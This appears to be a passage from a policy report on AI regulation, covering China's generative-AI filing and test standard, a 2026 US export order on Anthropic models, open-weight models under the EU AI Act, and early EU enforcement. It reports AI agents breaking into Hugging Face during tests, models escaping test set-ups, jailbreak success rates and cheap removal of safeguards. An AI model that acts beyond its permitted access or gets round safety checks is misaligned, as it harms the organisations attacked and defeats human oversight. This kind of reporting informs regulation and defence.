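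Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* explains that this includes all typical public chatbots and image generators. A bank that uses a model only to search its own documents doesn't have to file, but it would probably have to if it put the same model into a public app.

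The Measures treat the provider as the producer of the content. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. Officials can inspect a service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. They can order a provider to suspend a service in serious cases, and can have foreign services blocked.

### Filing, registration and the wait

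A company with its own model applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and completes the filing with the national office. An app that only calls an already filed model needs a simpler registration with the local office. Either way, the app must display the model's name and filing or registration number.

The number of filed services has grown quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* lists 302 at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 a year later. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245, plus 955 registered apps, according to the latest notice of completed filings from the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). In September and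 October alone, 133 services completed the filing, more than half as many as in all of 2024.

Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, quoted by ChinaTalk, says lawyers have observed that many companies now only have to register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, also quoted by ChinaTalk, found that regulators had begun to treat registration more like a licence. Sheehan's description seems closer for a company with its own model. The older algorithm registration was largely a formality, but the authorities test large models directly, in several rounds. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape* estimates that the process typically takes two to five months.

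### The standard behind the assessment

The Measures don't specify what a safe model is. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, did so in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), a national standard based on that document, took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud helped draft the national standard.

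The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", including inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, and pornography;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy;
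- two failures of accuracy and reliability, which matter mainly for services such as medical or financial information.

The assessment covers training data, the model and the safeguards around the service. A company can't use a data source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". It must also filter all its training data. Assessors then check by hand at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass. They also use software to check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

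To test the model, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company has some freedom over the remaining 870. Two smaller banks, each with at least 500 questions, test whether the model refuses what it should and answers what it should. The company must update all three banks at least once a month. It must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly.

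The standard's main text sets the 5% limit and a 90% pass rate for the model's answers. Most of the other figures come from an appendix of reference methods. In a note on the Standardization Administration of China's text, CSET's translators say it is "unclear how enforceable" the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese developers and how quickly they release models.

### One round of testing

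Suppose a start-up tests a new chatbot with the smallest samples the standard allows, and fails the first round.

| Check | Questions | Required | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 900 | 921 | 917 |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 900 | 934 | 928 |
| Refusals of questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 285 (95%) | 294 | 287 |
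| Refusals of questions it should answer | 300 | At most 15 (5%) | 24 | 13 |

The chatbot failed the first round because it refused 8% of the questions it should have answered, and one failed check makes the whole result non-compliant. The start-up retrained it to refuse less often. The retrained chatbot gave a few more bad answers but passed the second round.

The limit on refusals is a good idea for any safety test, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In China it also has a political purpose. The questions a general chatbot must answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore can't just make its chatbot refuse to discuss these subjects, and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

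The standard applies the 90% pass rate to the model's raw output, before any filter blocks or changes an answer, so the rate is less lenient than it looks. The more serious weakness is that one score covers all the risks. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could get every one wrong and still pass, provided it failed no more than 75 others. This matters much more for answers that could help someone kill a large number of people, where a single failure might be too many, than for mildly biased text.

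### Weapons, agents and private use

None of the 31 risks is specifically about chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A tester could include a question about nerve gas under terrorism or national security, but the standard doesn't require one. Testers also mainly ask models questions and judge the answers, which would reveal little about an agent that gives acceptable answers while copying passwords from a customer's network. Zhao likewise finds in *China's new AI rules* that the country's earlier regulations gave only limited guidance on autonomous agents.

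The filing system also leaves out internal company use, non-public research and overseas operations, according to ChinaTalk. If a Chinese developer's unreleased model broke into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the Interim Measures would probably not apply. California's SB 53 does better because it covers internal use. A Chinese company can also release an open-weight model to users abroad without the filters it uses on its domestic service.

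A service can change a good deal after approval. The registry generally tracks families of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry, and most new versions don't appear in it. The standard requires a company to have a procedure for repeating its own safety assessment after an important update, but this is a much weaker check than the government's testing before launch. In September and October 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded 133 new filings and only one change to an existing filing. It seems unlikely that only one of more than a thousand services changed significantly in two months.

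### How safe are the models?

There is little evidence on whether filing has made Chinese models safer. Filing doesn't even guarantee control over political content. In early 2024, after China had approved more than 40 models, The Decoder reported an experiment in which users could still get Chinese models to discuss sensitive topics.

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several DeepSeek models for misuse risks. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the most secure of these models, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, the model is now well over a year old, and the test is weak evidence about DeepSeek's Chinese app, which can add its own filters. But these limitations alone are unlikely to explain so large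 a gap, which is consistent with a standard that focuses far more on forbidden speech than on help with dangerous activities.

### New duties in 2026

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes the statute's first general article on AI. The article commits the state to improving ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it doesn't give developers a new test to pass. New ethics measures that followed in the spring require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, and they require expert review for some high-risk activities. They may therefore cover research that the Interim Measures exempt.

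The rules on human-like chatbots are much more specific. They took effect on 15 July, three months after the rules were published, and cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service bots or work assistants (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. Providers must also show a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use. People who use a service in short sessions won't see this reminder, which is also true of California's three-hour reminder.

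If a provider detects that a user intends suicide, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, which goes beyond the referrals that California requires. This could save lives, but it requires the provider to monitor very private conversations. An adult who fears that a chatbot will alert a relative may stop confiding in it.

The new rules also partly address the problem of updates. A provider must assess its service before launch, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial officials review the assessment reports each year, and app stores must check that a service has completed its assessment and filing before they list it. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), far below the EU's, so an order to stop the service is the greater threat.

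### The American order of June 2026

The US has no general law requiring approval before release, but in June 2026 its government effectively took two models off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the US. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

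Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows the department to require a company to get a licence when its products might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

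Both grounds are weak for an order this broad. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that a user receives only the model's answer, not its parameters or code. The military-intelligence rule also covers particular countries, while the order applied to foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

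The evidence behind the order is disputed too. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards, but that the demonstration had found only minor, previously known software flaws. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export controls bureau, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He added that such letters don't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global.

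On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the department withdrew the controls on both models four days later, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable. The withdrawal didn't settle whether the order had been lawful.

This was much faster than any Chinese filing, but a company could hardly have prepared for it, whereas a Chinese developer can look up the 31 risks and the pass rates in advance. Anthropic itself argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

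### Is prior approval more resilient?

The best argument for China's system is that officials can adapt it without passing a new statute. The 2023 Measures contain no technical thresholds, so a committee can revise the tests while the duty to pass them stays the same. The 2025 standard already included rules for models that run on a user's device, including ones on security updates and safety logs. Three such services for phones completed the filing in autumn 2026. The question banks also change monthly, far more often than the EU reviews its labelling code.

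But most of that flexibility comes from the standard, and the EU could update its tests just as often without requiring permission to launch. Approval adds the power to block a bad service before it reaches the public. That power is useful for a companion app aimed at children, where harm starts with the first users, but less so for a model that the company replaces a few months later, especially if the registry doesn't show the new version.

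The approval process has serious drawbacks. Waiting two to five months can use up much of the time before a model is out of date, and a small company may have no other product to sell in the meantime. The test also enforces censorship, since its first group of risks includes criticism that people in other countries are free to publish. Providers must screen what users type and take measures such as suspending service for those who repeatedly enter illegal or "unhealthy" material. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes how many services completed the process, but its notice doesn't include test scores or the number of rejections, so outsiders can't tell how often the tests stop a dangerous model.

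Another country could copy the procedure without the political categories. It could require tests of whether a model helps users with weapons or cyberattacks, set a separate pass mark for each severe risk, and make companies refile after major updates. But approval before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-ins at Hugging Face and the four cases that Anthropic disclosed, because they all happened during tests. To prevent such incidents, a rule would have to apply before a developer connects a powerful agent to tools and a network, even if the developer never plans to sell the model.

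## Open-weight and modified models

Most AI law assumes that a company still controls its model after release. If something goes wrong, the company can tighten a filter, close an account or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this to the copies other people run, because anyone can download the parameters, alter them and use them on a private computer.

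### What a developer can't take back

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, external filters and bans on abusive users all depend on control over access. A developer therefore loses these safeguards when it publishes the weights. Refusal training stays in the model, but someone with the weights can often remove it with further training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing for GLM-5.3, an unusually strong hacking model from the Chinese company Zhipu.

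Attackers may not need to spend even that. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They published the result for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI had a similar experience with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task until testers repeated the request a few times.

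If the AI Office orders a provider to withdraw a model that runs only on the provider's own servers, the provider can cut off access within hours. If the model is open-weight, the provider might take down the official download page, but every existing copy would still work.

### When the AI Act exempts open models

The EU treats openness as a partial substitute for documentation. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts providers of open-source GPAI models from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. Article 54 also exempts them from appointing an authorised representative, the EU contact that foreign providers otherwise need. They must still have a copyright policy and summarise their training data, because publishing a model doesn't necessarily reveal that data (European Commission, 2025).

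A model doesn't qualify just because it can be downloaded. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute it for free, and the provider must publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. A licence doesn't meet these conditions if it limits use to research or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. That could affect some Chinese developers, since the House Homeland Security Committee reports that their new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separately.

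A licence can reasonably restrict dangerous uses, but restricting modification is riskier. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that commercial providers use contracts to control what customers may change, and warns that such terms could cause problems for open models. A developer might therefore lose the exemption for open models by forbidding people to train away its safeguards, but would keep it if the licence didn't mention safeguards.

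None of these exemptions apply if the model poses systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open licence is then not enough to exempt the provider. The provider must notify the Commission, meet the duties in Article 55 and, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. The exemptions should end there, but some of the duties are hard to carry out after release. The provider has to keep reducing systemic risk throughout the model's life, yet it can't update copies it doesn't control. A representative can answer letters and hand over documents but can't recall those copies either.

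A foreign developer can also stay outside the Act by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company obtains the model outside the EU and sells EU customers a product built on it, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. A small software firm could then have to carry out a full systemic-risk assessment of a model it didn't train and knows little about.

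Open-source AI systems have a separate exemption. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't apply to them unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties under Article 50.

### The one-third rule

People constantly modify open models, mostly by fine-tuning, which means training them a little further on new examples. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an "indicative criterion", the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

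Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model in the systemic-risk class, and another company fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP. The threshold for becoming a provider is a third of the original compute, or 10^25 FLOP. The company has used a thousandth of that amount, so it does not become a provider.

If a modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. The table compares the same fine-tuning run with each limit and includes a smaller model for contrast.

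| Original training compute | Does the modifier know it? | Limit for the modifier | 10^22 as a share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 (systemic risk) | Yes | 10^25 | 0.1% |
| 3 × 10^25 (systemic risk) | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.3% |
| 3 × 10^24 (other GPAI) | Yes | 10^24 | 1% |
| 3 × 10^24 (other GPAI) | No | 3.3 × 10^22 | 30% |

The modifier falls outside the rules in every case. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, fine-tuning with 10^22 FLOP would cost about $17,000, and reaching the limit of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $17 million. Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 reportedly costs a few thousand dollars.

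The Commission set the limit this high because it considers that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. On this view, Zhipu should have assumed before release that someone would remove GLM-5.3's safeguards. A low limit would also burden researchers and small companies whose changes are mostly harmless. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet its criterion and that its approach may change.

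Compute measures how much training someone added, which is a poor guide to whether they removed a safeguard. Because the one-third compute threshold is only indicative, the European Commission could add another test to its guidelines without amending the Act. For example, it could treat anyone who publishes a version of a systemic-risk model with its safeguards deliberately removed as the provider of that version. However, the Commission's FAQ currently says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

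Anyone who modifies a model and sells a chatbot built on it still has the duties of a system provider, but has no duty to assess what others could do with the modified model.

### Four months behind, or ten

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the test. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the best open models have been an average of four months behind in general ability since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on LessWrong, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't train their models on. Public scores may therefore understate the gap.

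In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six or seven months earlier. The newest result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. It matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same while open models have become more skilled.

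All of these estimates are shorter than the year between Illinois audits. Restrictions on a closed model therefore give defenders limited time to prepare, and they have to use it. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Five months later, GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could also build complete attacks by itself.

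Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for only about $1,000 each. Mozilla's developers had already published the fixes, but users had not yet received the update.

### American companies and Chinese models

Price explains much of the demand for open models. AISI estimates that one long run of its simulated attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Open models have also improved. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its business.

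In November, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither company has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models.

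The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison is strongest on traceability. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin, which makes it even harder to find than telecoms equipment. The comparison is weaker on control, because a model on an American server needs no connection to its developer, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The Airbnb and DoorDash examples are evidence that companies depend on these models, but not that customers have been harmed. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also reports that the chairmen recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

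### What attackers do with them

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) explains that attackers combine software designed for testing a network's defences with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

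Over a few days in late September and early October, attacks breached several of South Korea's largest banks. Public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee describe an attacker who used an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

These findings don't show how many attacks would have failed without open models. The NCSC names illegal resellers, who can supply closed models, as another source. It also found that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. Better basic security would therefore prevent much of the damage whichever model the attacker used, though a hospital with a small IT team may not make those improvements in time.

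### The case for openness

Publishing weights lets outsiders study a model without the developer's permission. METR had to negotiate its access to Anthropic and accept redactions, whereas any university can test GLM-5.3 for as long as it likes. AISI says some kinds of safety research, including some of its own, need the weights. But Rost's argument about disclosure applies here too, because an inspector can't tell how a model will behave in use just by having the weights.

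Open models also make their users less dependent on a few companies and on the governments that regulate those companies. When the US Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5, customers around the world lost access to it for more than two weeks. A company running an open model on its own servers would not have been affected. Such a company can also keep its data private and rely on a version that no supplier can change or discontinue. Competition from cheap open models also puts downward pressure on closed developers' prices.

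Defenders also use open-weight models. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help protect itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

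Both describe something real, but most of the benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous model available. Airbnb, for example, could summarise support calls with a model that has weak hacking skills. The case for openness is therefore strong for the great majority of models and much weaker for the few with the most advanced cyber or biological skills, where a mistaken release can't be undone.

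### Where regulators can still act

The best opportunity to regulate open-weight models comes before release. A developer's risk assessment should assume that people will remove the safeguards, and it should justify publishing the weights as a separate decision from offering the model as a service. Moonshot left about a month between those two steps with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A law could require such an interval for every open model in the systemic-risk class, so that a public institute could test the model while the developer could still withdraw it. Honest users would face a short delay. The requirement would work only on developers that want lawful access to the market, which is a reason to coordinate with China. In August, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly didn't cover open ones.

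After a model is released, regulators can reach large hosts and cloud companies more easily than anonymous users. Under the EU guidelines, the provider is whoever developed and uploaded the model, not the site that hosts it, but a host can still remove versions advertised as having no safeguards. Cloud companies can watch for attacks launched from their servers. Both measures become less effective as capable models get small enough to run on home computers, which nobody monitors. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best AI from a year or less earlier.

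Businesses that build on open models are the easiest to regulate, because they have names, addresses and customers. A law could require them to record which model each product uses, where they got it and what they changed. If researchers found a hidden flaw in a Qwen model, Airbnb could use these records to tell which of its services were affected, and a regulator could set a deadline for replacing the model. DoorDash's estimate suggests that some systems would need a deadline months away, so companies should plan replacements in advance.

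## Investigations and fines under the AI laws

The European Commission has been able to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned more than 30 companies but announced no formal investigation or fine under these rules. California can already fine the largest developers, and New York will be able to from January. However, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than a company of Anthropic's size earns in ten minutes.

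### The EU's enforcement ladder

The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office move from questions to tests, orders and fines. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the formal powers as an escalating sequence. The table adds the informal step that comes before them.

| Step | When the Commission can use it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | At any time | Ask questions and press for improvements informally |
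| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs evidence of whether a provider complies | Demand technical documentation, Model Reports and other material |
| Model evaluation (Article 92) | That material is insufficient, or the Scientific Panel warns of a systemic risk | Test the model or appoint experts, with access to the source code if necessary |
| Order (Article 93) | It finds a breach or a serious systemic risk | Require compliance or new safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
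| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls "a first tool of choice". These talks began in 2025, when the Act's duties already applied but the office could not enforce them, so a developer could decline a request. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. A developer that now refuses a formal request for access to evaluate its model risks a fine for the refusal alone, even if the model turns out to be safe.

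A company that refuses to give the AI Office information or access faces the same maximum fine as one that neglects a safety duty. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* sets a single maximum of 3% of turnover or €15 million, and Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101)* lists refused access among the breaches that article covers, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for withheld information or access. Misleading answers can also bring a fine. These fines are an important protection because the AI Office gets most of its evidence from the companies it supervises.

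A developer has several chances to settle before the Commission imposes anything. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before requesting access to a model or ordering a change. If the office found that OpenAI's test environments were insecure, the company could offer to keep untested models off the internet and let an outside expert check the arrangement. The Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the case without a fine, much as it does in competition cases.

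Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must take account of commitments the company has made, including those in a code of practice. The company can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the court can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, so a company could also challenge a recall. An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a decision, but the company can ask the court to suspend it.

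Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This grace period probably matters little for the most capable models, because developers replace them so quickly.

### August to December 2026

Before its new powers began, the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their AI agents, Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

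The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU and had found the office very cooperative until then.

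The requests covered the safety and security of the most advanced models, as well as copyright and transparency, according to Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Most went to companies that were not yet in regular contact with the AI Office. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, likewise said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. The two companies whose agents had caused the most alarm may therefore not have received formal requests in the first round.

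The Commission's tone hardened in September. By the 10th, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both. The next day Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

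In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Two days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both American companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the two had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient. Virkkunen said the requests covered outside evaluation, monitoring and security, including whether developers run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

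The Commission asked both companies for more information in November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Investigating the companies on that basis would test the disputed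 question of whether the Act covers models before release.

Information requests suit these incidents better than the stronger powers do, at least at first. The break-ins were partly failures of the test set-up, such as an unintended internet connection. An evaluation under Article 92 can show how a model behaves, but it reveals much less about how a company isolates that model during its own tests, for which the company's logs and configuration records would be more useful. A recall, the most severe order, would achieve nothing for a research model that was never on the market.

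### Sensible dialogue or weakness?

Defenders of the Commission's slow start can point to how it enforced the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The law's main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that the cases persuaded platforms to take the law seriously. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have acted at about the same pace.

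Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applied to the July tests. The answer may depend on facts that only the developers know, such as whether their European staff were already using the models. If the Commission imposed a fine before establishing those facts, it could lose in court, and other developers could then cite the judgment whenever the AI Office asked about an unreleased model.

Critics reply that delay also has drawbacks. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". In November three other organisations and a group of researchers urged EU leaders to support the whole sequence of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. In their open letter, which Uuk summarises, they also called for more capacity to check what developers report about themselves, such as their compute use and test results.

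The defence is stronger for the first round of requests than for what followed. The AI Office already had a relationship with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it made sense to ask informally first and move to a formal request when their documents proved inadequate. But the Commission did not confirm this publicly until October, about three months after the Hugging Face attack. By the time a formal investigation opens, the attack will be five or six months old. The comparison with the Digital Services Act is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because a platform's complaints system may not change much in half a year, whereas an AI company may have replaced the model involved and the safeguards that failed.

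Binding commitments could reduce the delay. A fine requires findings about past conduct and will probably lead to years of litigation, but a developer could agree within weeks to isolate its tests properly, especially if it has already started doing so. The Commission should publish the terms, though. If it accepted a vague or secret promise, other developers would learn little about what it expects of them.

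### Seventy-two people and 27 governments

The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, a Commission official told Soares. Other counts differ slightly. Virkkunen told the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the safety unit had more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*). The Next Web reported that the unit that would use the new powers had 36.

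By the first of these counts, the two teams together have 72 people, or about two for each company that received a request in August. They can't spend all their time on those companies, because the Digital Omnibus also made the office responsible for supervising many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget and would bring the total to 110 if they all went to these teams. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

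Touzet advises concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models. That seems right, because most large-scale risk comes from a handful of companies and a missing copyright policy can wait. The office has also set up channels for employees, members of the public and companies that build on a model to report violations. These should help it find problems that its own staff would miss, although reading the reports will take time. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, now advises the office on testing models.

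National governments are further behind. The AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models, but national authorities are responsible for most AI systems built by other companies. Each member state had to name a single contact point for this work by 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission they had done so, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高.

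The delay has done limited damage so far, because the rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. But the bans and the transparency duties already apply. If a small company sells a chatbot that hides that it is a machine, a national authority normally has to act, and a customer may not know which authority to contact. The European Commission says that effective enforcement depends on member states giving these authorities enough resources.

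### Pressure from Washington

Many of the most capable models come from American companies, so the EU's first large fine under the AI Act will probably affect trade. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large technology platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. He also threatened "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web.

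There is no public evidence that these threats have delayed a decision about OpenAI or Anthropic. The Google fine is some evidence that the Commission will penalise an American company despite them, and the requests to Chinese companies make it harder to argue that the AI Act is aimed at the United States. But even a small first fine could provoke retaliation, which gives the Commission a political reason, as well as the practical one, to prefer binding commitments.

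The pressure may also ease. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Brussels renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump would make one more likely, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with the new Congress but said it would take time. Regulators who open an investigation in January will still have to deal with the current administration.

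### Fines measured in revenue

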